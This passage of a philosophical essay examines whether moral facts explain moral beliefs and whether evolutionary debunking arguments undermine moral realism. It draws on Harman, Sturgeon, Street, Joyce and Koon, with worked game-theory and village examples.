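A realist could object to treating borrowing only as a problem, because people don't copy everything their neighbours do. If a people knows several neighbours' customs and adopts one, its choice is partly a judgment about which is best. Twenty peoples who each preferred the same norm to its rivals might then provide twenty pieces of evidence, even if only one of them invented it. Similarly, a witness at the police line-up who hears several suspects named, then picks number 7 and rules out number 4, may add evidence that a witness who merely repeats "number 7" does not.

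This is a good reply if the borrowers chose what to adopt. Conquered peoples often couldn't refuse, and the subjects who paid the jizya had a financial reason to agree with their rulers. The philosopher David Wong, in another comment on Curry and colleagues' paper, warns that behaviours can become common for contingent reasons, so their being common doesn't show that they promote cooperation better. To detect choice, historians would need to know which norms the borrowers turned down. Societies are selecting if they adopt 60 percent of the norms of fair dealing they encounter but only 20 percent of the norms that allow cheating foreigners. If they adopt both kinds at the same rate, they are just copying.

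People who select among moral views may still not be selecting for truth. Merchants may take up fair dealing because they see that cheating is wrong or because they see that honest towns get more trade. Enke's *Market exposure and human morality* provides some evidence for the commercial explanation. He examined the folklore of 943 pre-industrial groups and found that groups with money and trade between communities gave more prominence to trust and universalist moral values. To better isolate the effect of markets, he also compared neighbouring societies, which probably share much of their ancestry and history, but he calls this evidence tentative.

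If Enke is right, concern for strangers is a less useful test than it seemed. The worked example gave it a probability of only 0.2 under the pressure hypothesis, but the probability should be higher for societies that trade. Stronger evidence for realism would be a society that adopted a neighbour's norm to its own disadvantage, when no conqueror required it and the society did not stand to gain from trade.

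## Whether moral facts are needed to explain moral beliefs

Even if a society adopted a norm that went against its own interests, this would support realism only if the norm's truth helped explain why people adopted it. The philosopher Gilbert Harman gave an influential reason to doubt that moral truth ever explains what anyone believes.

### The proton and the cat

In *Ethics and observation*, Harman (1977) compares two immediate judgments. A physicist sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber, a device that makes the tracks of charged particles visible, and thinks, "There goes a proton." Someone else rounds a corner, sees children pour gasoline on a cat and ignite it, and thinks that what they are doing is wrong. Both people rely on what they already know. For example, a person who had never heard of protons would see only a white streak.

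The two cases seem to need different explanations. The physicist's training partly explains why she thought of a proton, but something also had to make the trail, and it is reasonable to suppose a proton did. If her training and expectations could explain the thought just as well without a proton, the thought would not be evidence of one. To explain the other observer's thought, we have to suppose that a cat was burning and that he has certain moral feelings, perhaps from his upbringing. We don't seem to need to assume that burning cats is wrong. Harman says the truth of the judgment seems "completely irrelevant" to why the observer made it.

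Harman allows that people can test moral principles in one sense. Suppose five hospital patients will die unless each gets a different organ, and a healthy man could supply all five. The principle that one should always save five people rather than one implies that the doctor should kill him for his organs. Almost everyone thinks that would be wrong, so the case counts against the principle. But this only tests the principle against people's moral feelings, and Harman asks whether those feelings respond to any moral facts.

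An objector might say that the children burned the cat out of perversity, *because* it was wrong. The wrongness would then explain the burning and, through it, the observer's thought. Harman replies that the children's belief that it was wrong would explain the burning, whether or not the belief was true. He also compares morality with mathematics, since numbers don't cause anything either. Physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, so their observations support it indirectly, but Harman finds no such use for moral principles.

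His argument can be put in four lines:

1. People's moral judgments are evidence of moral facts only if moral facts help to explain the judgments, or reduce to facts that do.
2. Moral facts do not themselves help to explain the judgments.
3. They do not reduce to facts that do.
4. So people's moral judgments are not evidence of moral facts.

The clause about reduction allows for things like the average American. Facts about the average American don't explain what any particular American does, but we know exactly how to calculate them from facts about individuals. Nobody can say precisely how facts about colours reduce to facts about surfaces, light and eyes, but they make explanations simpler, as when we say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. Harman thinks that moral facts have neither advantage, because we have no precise reduction of them and it always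 seems more accurate to explain a moral judgment by the person's moral views.

*Do Normative Facts Need to Explain?* (2000) presents Harman as inferring that there are no moral facts. His own chapters are more cautious and leave open the possibility that moral facts reduce to facts about people's interests and roles. According to Cline's *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin* (2015), Harman in the end favoured such a reduction, and so denied line 3.

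Convergence makes the debunking argument harder to complete. If ten societies that never met all condemn promise-breaking, upbringing may explain why each person in them does so, but not why all ten bring up their children in the same way. A realist could grant everything Harman says about the person who sees a cat being burned and still propose that moral facts explain the upbringing. To block this, the debunker also needs a non-moral explanation of the shared moral feelings. Natural selection is the usual candidate, and Street argues that it is a more parsimonious explanation than the detection of moral truths.

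### Would they have believed it anyway?

Nicholas Sturgeon replied to Harman that moral facts explain a great deal. Sturgeon is one of the Cornell realists, naturalists who think that natural facts make up moral facts, but that no non-moral description captures what all wrong acts have in common. They compare wrongness to pain, which can consist of different physical states in different creatures.

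In one of Sturgeon's examples, Hitler ordered the deaths of millions because he was morally depraved. In another, a man named Woodworth saw to his own comfort instead of organising a proper search for some missing people because he was "no damn good". Cline includes the Woodworth explanation in a list of such cases.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare quote the test that Sturgeon uses to defend moral explanations. If a fact is completely irrelevant to why something happened, it would have happened even without that fact. Hitler would not have ordered the killings if he had not been depraved, so his depravity is not completely irrelevant to why he ordered them. The test gives the same result for the burning of a cat, where Cline calls the burner Albert and the witness Jane. For Albert's act not to have been wrong, he would have had to do something else to the cat, such as washing it, and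 then Jane would not have thought that he was doing wrong. So her judgment depends on whether the act is wrong.

This may look like a trick, because the obvious test of whether wrongness matters is to keep the gasoline and the flames and remove only the wrongness. Sturgeon would say that this is impossible. Most philosophers, realist or not, think that moral facts *supervene* on natural facts, which means that two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. If burning a cat for fun is wrong, any possible act that is otherwise exactly like it is also wrong.

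The test therefore assumes that Jane's moral views are roughly correct. Sturgeon defends this by arguing that Harman likewise assumes the physicist's theory is roughly true, but doesn't do the same for Jane's moral views. If physicists were badly mistaken about what causes vapour trails, the physicist would have thought "proton" without any proton being there.

That is a fair answer to anyone who says that moral facts would explain nothing even if they existed. It is much weaker evidence that they do exist, because the test is too easy to pass. Someone might believe that Zeus necessarily hates cruelty. On that assumption, Albert could have avoided Zeus's hatred only by doing something harmless, which Jane would not have condemned. Zeus's hatred therefore passes the test, but it doesn't explain what Jane thinks. Harman made a similar complaint in his reply to Sturgeon, asking for a believable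 account of *how* the wrongness of an act could lead anyone to disapprove of it.

The test is just as easy to pass when a whole society holds the belief. Suppose promise-breaking is wrong because it ruins cooperation. If it were not wrong, it would have to be harmless, and ten societies would probably not have condemned it. But the pressure hypothesis also predicts that societies won't condemn a harmless practice, so the result doesn't favour the realist over the debunker.

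Supervenience is a problem for the debunker's claim that selection screens off moral truth. In the police line-up example, number 7 could be guilty or innocent while the newspaper photograph stayed the same. But promise-breaking can't be wrong in one case and permissible in another if all its effects are the same, so it is unclear what the debunker is comparing.

The debunker can answer that people may be unsure which moral theory is correct. Two doctors might agree about everything that will happen to the man in Room 306 and the other five patients, and still disagree about whether it is wrong to kill him. Each can ask how likely the public would be to condemn the killing if she is right, and how likely if her colleague is. Whether the public's reaction is evidence for either view depends on comparing these likelihoods, which Sturgeon's test doesn't do. If an evolved aversion to killing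 bystanders would lead people to condemn the killing either way, their reaction supports neither doctor.

### Explaining without pushing

*The Explanationist Argument For Moral Realism* (Sinclair, 2011) describes one answer to Harman's demand, from Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit. Suppose that water boils in a sealed glass container and the glass cracks. Particular molecules struck particular bonds in the glass. The temperature, a kind of average over all the molecules, didn't strike anything, but it guaranteed that some molecules would hit hard enough. If those ones had missed, others would have cracked the glass. A list of the molecules that did the damage leaves out this guarantee. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the temperature a *programme explanation*, because the higher-level property guarantees the result as a computer program does, while the physical work goes on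 at a lower level.

David Brink, whom Sinclair quotes, gives a moral example. Racial oppression in apartheid South Africa consisted in particular laws and restrictions, and it caused protest. If the laws had been slightly different, there would still have been oppression, and people would still have protested. So the oppression seems to explain the protests better than the exact laws do.

Jane's belief fits this model less well. Boiling water cracks that kind of glass whenever the circumstances are the same, but people have often watched wrong acts without objecting. A wrong act must have some feature that makes it wrong, but only witnesses who are already good at recognising wrongness can be counted on to notice that feature and mind it. The realist was trying to show that people have this ability, so the explanation can't assume it.

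Alexander Miller worked out how programme explanation might apply to morality and concluded that it doesn't help the realist. Someone who knew what every molecule did, and what the molecules would have done in every similar situation, would learn nothing from being told the temperature. Likewise, someone who had the complete natural explanation of a moral belief, and knew how things would have gone in similar situations, would learn nothing from being told that the act was wrong. On this view, moral explanations seem informative only because we lack this knowledge. Mark Nelson defended moral explanations against this objection, and Miller replied in *Moral Realism and Program Explanation* that Nelson's argument fails.

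Miller's standard is probably too strict. As Sturgeon points out against arguments of this kind, it would also rule out DNA and people's thoughts, since a being who knew enough physics could do without them. A narrower objection to moral explanations is more damaging. We keep temperature partly because no other simple description covers all the arrangements of molecules that would crack the glass. But apartheid can also be described, in terms its supporters could accept, as a set of laws that denied most of the population the vote, the ownership of most land and freedom of movement. This description also covers Brink's alternative laws, and it predicts the protests about as well as a moral description does.

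Cline makes a related point about realists' most convincing examples, such as "kindness encourages friendship" and "honesty engenders trust". Philosophers call words like "kind" and "honest" *thick* because they seem to both describe and evaluate, while *thin* words like "good" and "wrong" only evaluate. Cline draws on Pekka Väyrynen, who argues that the evaluation comes from attitudes speakers usually share rather than from a thick word's meaning. Somebody who thinks kindness is a weakness can still agree that it wins friends. If Väyrynen is right, which is controversial, kind behaviour explains the friendship, and whether that behaviour is good is a separate question. The Cornell realist must then either identify goodness with something that non-moral words can describe or rely on weaker examples, such as the claim that Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize.

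Brian Leiter objects even to the example of honesty, because he thinks trust comes from the *appearance* of honesty. People trust skilled swindlers and may distrust an honest man who seems nervous. Sinclair answers that not every case depends on appearances. Injustice may provoke violence from people who have no concept of justice, and where perceptions of injustice do matter, real injustice may have caused them.

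Sinclair nevertheless thinks that realism doesn't follow from good moral explanations. Everyone can agree that people find a sentence like "injustice caused the revolt" informative. Saying that "injustice" refers to a moral property is a further step, and an anti-realist may say that the word expresses an attitude. A farmer who says that filthy weather ruined the harvest gives a good explanation and also expresses his dislike of the weather, but nobody supposes that its filthiness damaged the crops in addition to the rain.

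### Luco's causal mechanism

Andrés Luco avoids some of these difficulties by specifying which natural facts are moral facts. He identifies them as facts about what would impartially promote well-being in a group that faces a social dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by not cooperating, whatever the others do, but everyone does worse if nobody cooperates than if everyone does. He argues that such facts have caused some progressive social changes.

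An invented village where ten families share an irrigation canal can show how this might work. A family that spends a day clearing the canal loses 3 units of well-being, and all ten families, including that one, gain 1 unit each. The family that works has a net loss of 2, so it would rather leave the job to the others. But if every family works for one day, each gains 10 and loses 3, for a net gain of 7. If nobody works, they all gain nothing.

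Suppose that five powerful families force the other five to do two days of work each. The first day subtracts 3 from a labouring family's 10, and the second, which is more tiring, subtracts 5. The labouring families end up with 2 and the powerful families with 10. This arrangement could then change as follows.

1. The forced arrangement fails to promote well-being impartially. It produces 60 units in total, where equal work would produce 70, and the labouring families bear the whole loss.
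2. Those families suffer, so they hide, work badly or threaten to leave.
3. The powerful families have to guard them. If this costs each powerful family 4, it is left with 6.
4. Everyone would now be better off with equal work, which gives each family 7, so the village adopts it.
5. Children grow up with the new rule and come to believe that it is wrong to force other people to do one's work.

Other villages with canals might go through the same steps without hearing of this village. If Luco is right about what moral facts are, the moral fact in step 1 helped cause the belief in step 5, and the belief is true. Premise 3 of the argument from convergence requires this sort of explanation.

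A debunker can tell the same story without any moral words. The labouring families suffered and resisted, guarding them became expensive, and the powerful families gave in. This account seems complete. Luco can accept it and say that it describes the moral fact in other terms, just as a chemist who talks only about H2O hasn't left out the water. He and the debunker disagree about whether wrongness *is* the failure to promote well-being impartially. The village example can't settle that, since someone who thinks forced labour is wrong because God forbids it, or because the labourers never consented, can accept every number in it.

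It is also doubtful that the *impartial* part of Luco's moral fact has much causal influence. Suppose the labouring families are easy to watch, so that each powerful family loses only 1 by guarding them. The powerful families then keep 9, which is more than the 7 they would get from equal work, and the forced labour continues. The labourers are no better off than before, but they have less power to impose losses on their masters. This doesn't prove the injustice is causally irrelevant, since a match can cause a fire even though it wouldn't have done so in the rain.

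But the powerful families would also resist a fair reform if it took them from 9 to 7. Both sides seem to be motivated by the prospect of losing something themselves. To show that fairness also matters, Luco would need evidence from a real case, such as the abolition of slavery, that people resist unfair burdens more strongly than equally heavy fair ones. Even then, Leiter could say that they resist because they *believe* the burdens are unfair.

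### Realism without moral causes

How serious this problem is for a realist depends on the kind of realism. Someone who identifies moral facts with particular natural facts, as Luco does, can treat moral facts as causes without further argument, because a moral fact causes whatever the natural fact causes. Defending the identification is the hard part. Cornell realists reject any such reduction but want to support moral claims as scientists support theirs, so they need irreducibly moral facts to explain some things.

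Most non-naturalists think moral facts cause nothing, although Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, urges them to stay open to the possibility that moral facts have effects. A non-naturalist who rules out any role for moral facts in explaining beliefs can't accept Harman's requirement that evidence for moral facts come from what those facts explain.

Enoch argues in *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism* (2007) that normative truths don't have to explain anything for us to be justified in believing in them. We believe in electrons because we need them to explain what we observe, and Enoch thinks that needing normative truths to deliberate is just as good a reason to believe in them. A woman deciding whether to leave her job, for example, tries to find out what she has most reason to do, and she doesn't think she can make an answer correct just by picking it.

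McPherson and Plunkett, in *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification*, set out the argument in more detail. People are justified in trusting a way of forming beliefs if they have to trust it to pursue a project that it would be irrational to give up. Deliberation is such a project, and it requires people to trust their normative commitments, which include a commitment to irreducible normative facts. So they are justified in believing in such facts, unless they find a stronger reason not to.

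McPherson and Plunkett object that needing a belief is not the right kind of reason to think it true. They imagine Hallie, who believes she sounds exactly like Steve Perry, the singer of Journey, when she sings in the shower. Her friends have told her otherwise, and she could tell by listening. Then a demon threatens to torture every sentient being if she stops believing it. This gives her an excellent reason to keep the belief, but no evidence that she sounds like Steve Perry.

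Enoch's best response is to ask what justifies inference to the best explanation. We need independent evidence before we trust a DNA test, but we rely on memory and on inference to the best explanation without first proving that they work. Enoch thinks we are entitled to rely on such methods because we can't do without them in projects that we can't reasonably give up. If that entitles us to rely on what we need for explanation, it should also entitle us to rely on what we need for deliberation.

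Worsnip's *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability* disputes the analogy between the two kinds of indispensability, and there does seem to be an important difference. Trails in a cloud chamber are more probable if there are charged particles. But people would have to decide what to do whether or not there were irreducible normative facts, so the need to decide doesn't make such facts more probable. Kelley's *Zetetic Indispensability and Epistemic Justification* tries to avoid the charge of wishful thinking by arguing that creatures like us need to believe in normative facts to be successful inquirers. Clarke-Doane's *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual* (2026) suggests that normative knowledge may be neither necessary nor sufficient for settling what to do.

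If Enoch's argument works, it shows that there are normative truths, but not that people's beliefs about them are accurate. In *The epistemological challenge to metanormative realism*, Enoch (2010) accepts that realists need to explain how we have access to these truths.

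## The debunking argument from fitness

Debunkers doubt that realists can explain this access, because they think evolution accounts for people's moral beliefs whether or not the beliefs are true. Harman's appeal to upbringing did not explain why unrelated societies share norms. Debunkers explain this by arguing that certain norms increase fitness wherever creatures depend on one another. A simple game shows how societies could come to share norms without anyone perceiving a moral truth.

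### How returning favours can pay

Two players play several rounds of a game. In each round, both choose whether to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, a player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so two players who care only about points will get 1 each when they could have had 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

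Repetition can change the result. Suppose that after each round the same two players meet again with probability w, and that players with more points leave more offspring, who inherit their strategy. A *tit-for-tat* player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. In a population of such players, everyone cooperates. A game lasts 1/(1 − w) rounds on average, so each player averages 3/(1 − w) points per game.

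A mutant who always defects gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). A mutant who alternates, defecting first, gets 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²).

| Chance of another round (w) | Tit-for-tat against itself | Always defect against tit-for-tat | Alternate against tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 6 | 6.7 |
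| 0.6 | 7.5 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| 2/3 | 9 | 7 | 9 |
| 0.9 | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |

A rare mutant plays almost entirely against tit-for-tat players, so it can invade only if it scores more against them than they score against each other. The defector can't do this if w is at least 1/2, and the alternator can't if w is at least 2/3. No other mutant can invade either when w is at least 2/3. Tit-for-tat responds only to the mutant's last move, so it is always about to either cooperate or defect, and no strategy scores more against it than the best of always cooperating, always defecting and alternating.

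Cooperation isn't inevitable, because a population of defectors is stable too. If w is 0.9, defectors get 10 points from each other, while a lone tit-for-tat player gets only 9 from them because it loses the first round. But if more than one in 21 of the tit-for-tat players' games are against each other, as might happen when relatives live close together, they do better than the defectors and their strategy begins to spread.

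These results hold for any agents with these payoffs, whether fishermen, bats or computer programs, as long as the agents recognise their partners and successful strategies spread. They don't depend on whether anyone *ought* to return favours. Every number in the table would be the same even if morality required people to repay kindness with harm.

However, tit-for-tat is only a pattern of behaviour, and a bat could follow it without having views about right and wrong. The debunker still has to explain how selection for such behaviour could lead to moral beliefs.

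### A dilemma for realists

In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, Street (2006) offers an explanation and uses it to argue against realism about all values, including the value of one's own survival. The argument applies to morality in particular, and runs roughly as follows.

1. Natural selection has greatly influenced which value judgments people make.
2. Either selection favoured these judgments because they were true independently of anyone's attitudes, or it did not.
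3. If it did not, most of them are probably mistaken, since only luck could have made them true.
4. The claim that it did is a poor scientific explanation of why people make these judgments.
5. So realists must either accept that most of our value judgments are probably mistaken or rely on a poor scientific explanation.

Street finds both options unacceptable and concludes that we should give up realism. Her constructivism avoids the dilemma because it makes value depend on what creatures already value. If selection made people care about their children, it also helped give them reason to look after those children, so there is no coincidence to explain.

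She supports premise 1 by pointing out that people almost everywhere think they have reason to stay alive, owe more to their own children than to strangers, and should return favours. They could have thought the opposite, but a creature that saw kinship as a reason to attack someone would soon have had no descendants. Chimpanzees also seem inclined to help those who have groomed them or shared food with them.

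On Street's account, our ancestors inherited tendencies to feel that certain situations call for certain responses, rather than beliefs such as that one ought to return favours. Once people had language, they turned many of these feelings into judgments, and they can also reject such a feeling on reflection. But she thinks that if humans had evolved to be more like lions, so that men often felt driven to kill other men's children and women didn't hold it against them, our considered views about infanticide would have been different too.

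To support premise 3, she imagines someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. It might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. There are so many possible sets of values that it would be just as lucky if the ones that helped our ancestors reproduce were also the true ones. Third-factor theorists reject this premise because they think something other than luck could explain why useful beliefs would be true.

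### Two explanations compared

Premise 4 depends on a comparison between two hypotheses. On the *tracking account*, selection favoured people who made true value judgments because it is useful to know what one has reason to do. On the *adaptive link account*, selection favoured certain judgments because they made people act in ways that helped them reproduce. On this second account, the judgment that one should return a favour works somewhat like the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot stove, since both link a situation to a useful response. The adaptive link account is the pressure hypothesis from the promise-keeping example, with natural selection as the pressure.

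Street argues that the adaptive link account is more parsimonious, clearer, and able to explain more of what people believe. It is more parsimonious because it doesn't need independent truths about value. Its parsimony matters less to someone who already has another reason to believe in such truths, as Enoch thinks he does, or to a naturalist who identifies them with facts that scientists need anyway.

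Her point about clarity is harder for a non-naturalist to answer. An animal that notices a fire or a predator can escape it. But some truths are useless to know, and most animals would only waste energy on an organ for detecting very low-frequency radio waves. Non-natural moral truths can't physically harm anyone as a fire or a predator can, so the realist has to explain how knowing them would have helped our ancestors. The adaptive link account avoids this problem, because parents who think they should feed their children usually do, and children who eat are more likely to survive.

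A naturalist realist can say more, because natural facts often affect survival. If wrongness is, for example, a tendency to destroy cooperation, our ancestors had good reason to notice it. Street replies that we still have to find out which natural facts are the moral ones. Naturalists like Sturgeon and Brink do this partly by relying on moral judgments they already accept, which selection has influenced. It is hard to see how identifying wrongness with the right natural property could have helped anyone leave more children.

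The adaptive link account also explains some judgments that we now think are mistaken. People tend to favour members of their own group, although many now believe that being an outsider is not in itself a reason for worse treatment. If they are right, a tracking theorist can't say that people favour insiders because it is true that they should. The adaptive link theorist can say that insiders were more likely to be relatives or to return help. She can also explain why nobody thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. The habit would have been useless, whereas the tracking theorist can only say that the judgment would be false.

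A tracking theorist might answer that people perceive moral truth imperfectly, just as they see shapes well but suffer from optical illusions. But then she needs something like the adaptive link account to explain the errors, and has to say why it doesn't explain the true judgments as well. Favouritism towards insiders, unlike concern for strangers, is therefore more probable under pressure than under tracking, so finding it in many societies is evidence for pressure.

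### Undermining a belief without refuting it

*Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge* (Shafer-Landau, 2012) describes an example from Richard Joyce's debunking argument. In it, a pill makes people believe that Napoleon lost the battle of Waterloo and forget that they took the pill. Joyce thinks that if you learned you might have taken it, you should stop being confident that Napoleon lost, at least until you had checked.

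Joyce thinks natural selection may have given us our moral beliefs in a similar way. He suggests that humans evolved a capacity for moral judgment because it helped them resist temptation. Someone who thinks cheating her hunting partner is *wrong* is less likely to do it than someone who only sees that it may cost her a partner next year. Moral beliefs would have had this effect even if nothing was ever wrong.

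Learning about the pill takes away your reason for believing that Napoleon lost, but it isn't evidence that he won, as a soldier's letter describing his victory would be. Shafer-Landau gives another example, in which someone tells you that there are exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish in the sea. You then discover that he took the number from the US trade deficit. He could still be right, but you no longer have any reason to think so.

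If Joyce's argument works, we don't know that cruelty is wrong, but it doesn't follow that cruelty is permissible or that there are no moral truths. Street reaches anti-realism only by adding that we clearly do know some things about value, so a theory that implies we know almost nothing about it must be false. A realist could consistently avoid her conclusion by accepting that we have no moral knowledge, but Shafer-Landau says this option has "about zero appeal".

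He also thinks that the pill example proves too much if a belief is undermined whenever we can't rule out a bad cause, because nobody can rule out that a demon causes her beliefs about tables and chairs. The debunker therefore needs evidence that natural selection actually produced our moral beliefs.

### Did natural selection produce our moral beliefs?

Arnon and Yair Levy argue in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* that this evidence is weak. They suspect that Street chose convenient examples. Many people think that racism is deplorable and that we should protect future generations, although it is hard to see how these beliefs help anyone reproduce. Thinking it was fine to kill his stepchildren might help a man spread his genes, but few people think that.

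Critics of the debunking argument also say that evolutionary models don't predict the norms that debunkers want to explain. According to Hamilton's rule, selection favours helping a relative if rB > C, where r is how closely related the two are, B is the benefit to the relative and C is the cost to the helper. For full siblings, r is 1/2. If you would lose 2 units of fitness to give your sister 3, the rule predicts that you won't help her (½ × 3 is less than 2), but people who believe in family duties don't usually require the benefit to be twice the cost. Models of reciprocity like tit-for-tat mostly involve only two players, and they explain behaviour rather than beliefs. In experiments where people in many societies were asked to divide money, the offers people made and accepted varied a lot.

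Joyce's hypothesis has other problems. People need willpower to store food for the winter or turn down another slice of pie, as well as to resist cheating. If selection produced moral beliefs as a remedy for temptation, it may also have produced beliefs about what is prudent, and Joyce doesn't want to debunk those. Brain scans haven't revealed a region that is active in all and only moral judgments, although Levy and Levy concede that a moral sense wouldn't have to occupy its own region.

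Dale (2022), in *The evolution of moral belief*, replies with the more modest hypothesis that selection gave humans a general ability to learn norms, together with biases that make some norms more likely to catch on. His main example is incest. Almost all recorded societies prohibit it in some form, but they disagree about whether to include cousins. In Israeli kibbutzim, unrelated children who grew up together hardly ever married each other, even though nobody had told them not to. Dale infers that people inherit an aversion to sex with those they grew up with, which different cultures turn into different rules. He also mentions a survey of 78 cultures in which meat, which is especially likely to carry disease, was the most common target of food taboos.

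This fits the mixture of similarity and variation better than Street's hypothesis does. But disgust could plausibly help people avoid dangers like incest and bad meat, and fairness and promise-keeping fit that explanation less well. Dale suggests that people are born with a bias against hurting members of their own group and learn from their culture who belongs to it. That is plausible but hard to test, because it would fit so many different rules about harm.

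Levy and Levy suggest that a general rule against harming people might instead be a "good trick", a solution intelligent creatures are likely to find for themselves, like covering one's head in the sun. Dale objects that harming others often pays off in the short run, so people might not work out the rule on their own. Who is right hardly matters for the argument from convergence. If societies adopted the rule because it was useful, their agreement is no evidence that it is true, whether they invented the rule or inherited its psychological basis. The calculations about tit-for-tat work equally well if players copy successful neighbours instead of inheriting their strategies. However, as Levy and Levy point out, social learning can also spread beliefs because there is good evidence for them.

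In *Evolutionary Hypotheses and Moral Skepticism*, Isserow (2019) also doubts the debunkers' stories. She argues that feelings like guilt could have kept people honest without any moral judgments, so it isn't clear why selection would have added a capacity to make them. She considers the biologist Francisco Ayala's rival hypothesis that moral judgment is a by-product of the abilities to foresee consequences, prefer some outcomes to others and choose between actions. Foresight, for example, would have been useful for making tools. If Ayala is right, people may have discovered moral truths with the same general intelligence they use in physics.

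Street rejects explanations of this kind because she thinks the ability to recognise independent truths about value would have to be highly specialised, and so could no more arise by accident than the human eye could. Isserow answers that general reasoning may be enough to recognise these truths, and that it did not evolve by accident.

But Isserow doesn't think this rescues moral knowledge. She imagines Leia, who has taken either a placebo or a drug that causes random beliefs about colours, and doesn't know which. Leia looks at a square and thinks it is yellow. Isserow says that even if Leia only had the placebo, she doesn't *know* the square is yellow as long as she has no idea whether she had the drug. We may be in the same position if we can't tell whether our moral beliefs have a debunking history or a harmless one. Much depends on how likely the debunking history is, since Leia could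 reasonably trust her eyes if only one participant in a million got the drug. Isserow thinks the evidence about our moral past is too poor to give the debunking history a definite probability.

### Reasoning from selected premises

Even if selection influenced our moral beliefs, people may be able to correct for it. Shafer-Landau points out that some abolitionists grew up in the slave states of the American South and still concluded that slavery was wrong. If people can overcome the influence of their culture, perhaps they can also overcome that of their genes. He lists moral beliefs that don't seem to help anyone reproduce, such as the beliefs that we should be kind to small animals and speak truth to power, and suggests using them to check our other moral beliefs.

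A debunker might say that kindness to animals is a side effect of sympathy, which evolved because it was useful among humans. Shafer-Landau accepts that this could be true, but wants evidence that each such belief arose this way. He warns that if debunkers just assume there must be some evolutionary explanation, nothing could count against their theory.

Street has a more general reply. People who reflect on their values have to judge some of them by others, and selection has influenced all the values they start with. She compares this to sorting contaminated materials with contaminated tools. Suppose a woman cares about her neighbours' suffering, can't find a relevant difference between neighbours and foreigners, and concludes that foreigners' suffering matters too. She has reasoned her way to a belief that selection probably wouldn't have favoured. But she began with the belief that her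 neighbours' suffering matters, and if that belief was true only by luck, her conclusion was too.

One reply to the debunking argument would be to find premises that selection didn't influence. Huemer proposes formal principles, such as that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. But as Shafer-Landau says, nobody could work out from principles like this that cruelty is wrong.

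A better response is that Street's reply requires selection to have strongly influenced all of our starting points, which the evidence doesn't show. Dale's version of premise 1, which is easier to defend than Street's, includes only biases that compete with other influences from the beginning, and he admits that this may leave more room for rational reflection. If so, the debunker must choose between a strong premise with little evidence behind it and a weaker one that doesn't debunk all of our reasoning. But the other influences on our starting points may have had nothing to do with moral truth either.

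### Judging reliability without moral assumptions

Shafer-Landau also compares morality with perception, which evolved because it was useful too. We think our senses are mostly accurate because animals that misjudge where a cliff is tend to fall, but we only know about cliffs through our senses. If we can use some perceptions to check others, he thinks we should be allowed to do the same with moral beliefs.

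Koon (2021), in *The Epistemology of Evolutionary Debunking*, argues that vision and our moral sense differ in an important way. We can trust a faculty without first proving that it is reliable, but we should stop if the evidence from other sources suggests, on balance, that it is unreliable. What scientists know about evolution suggests that eyes evolved to give animals accurate information, whereas our moral sense evolved to make us cooperate.

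Koon illustrates the restriction to independent evidence with the example of Alex, who learns that a colleague has put a drug in his coffee that makes half the people who take it hallucinate geese. On his way home, Alex sees three geese and reasons that he can't be hallucinating, because he can see them. But he can't use the geese to show that his perception of geese is reliable. Koon thinks a realist similarly can't answer the debunker by saying that cooperation is obviously good and that a moral sense that evolved to promote it is therefore reliable. The belief that cooperation is good comes from the faculty in doubt.

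Katia Vavova, whom Koon quotes, objects that the debunker needs some idea of which moral beliefs are true to say that the useful ones are not. If we set aside everything we believe about morality, we have no such idea. The moral truth might be that people should cooperate, in which case selection pushed us toward the truth.

Koon replies with the story of Pete, who gets a clicking device from a physicist and is told that it detects "morphic resonance fields", which he has never heard of. Pete then learns that the manufacturer built it as a metronome and threw it away because it didn't keep time. He should stop believing that it detects these fields, although he still has no idea what they are or whether they exist. Koon's explanation is that things made for one purpose are useless for most others. The heart, for example, evolved to pump blood and can't do arithmetic or keep off the rain.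 *Recalibrating Evolutionary Debunking* (Koon 2024) adds the case of a belief chosen by roulette. We don't need to know anything about a subject to see that this is a bad way to form beliefs about it.

Pete's case shows that someone can lose a reason for belief without knowing anything about the subject. But Koon's explanation works best for a purpose picked at random, and cooperation and morality may not be as unrelated as hearts and arithmetic. Shafer-Landau suggests that some moral claims are part of what we mean by morality, so that a person who saw nothing wrong with genocide or betrayal wouldn't be using "wrong" in our sense. If that is right, we could know something about morality without relying on moral intuition. Koon would probably suspect that such claims about meaning are themselves moral intuitions. He also admits that his rule about independent evidence is the least secure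 part of his argument, because some epistemologists think we should weigh all the evidence together.

Vavova's objection limits what the debunker can conclude. Without making moral assumptions, he can't say that most moral beliefs are false, only that we have no good reason to think they are true.

### What this means for shared norms

Koon imagines a planet where everyone believes it is wrong to enter certain forests. The inhabitants can give no reason except that the forests are forbidden. Visiting scientists find large deposits of lead there and work out that the ground probably once contained radioactive thorium, which damaged eggs and sperm. Selection would have favoured individuals who felt obliged to stay away. Koon thinks that once the inhabitants hear this, they are no longer justified in believing that the forests are forbidden.

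Suppose the scientists find a second planet with the same geological history and the same taboo. The two species have never met, so their agreement is independent and is good evidence that radiation can lead creatures to feel this kind of obligation, but not that anyone really has it. Likewise, if fitness fully explains the norms that human societies share, the agreement between those societies adds no support for realism. Shafer-Landau notes that realists would then lose a reply they have long relied on when anti-realists bring up disagreement, which is that people widely agree on core moral claims.

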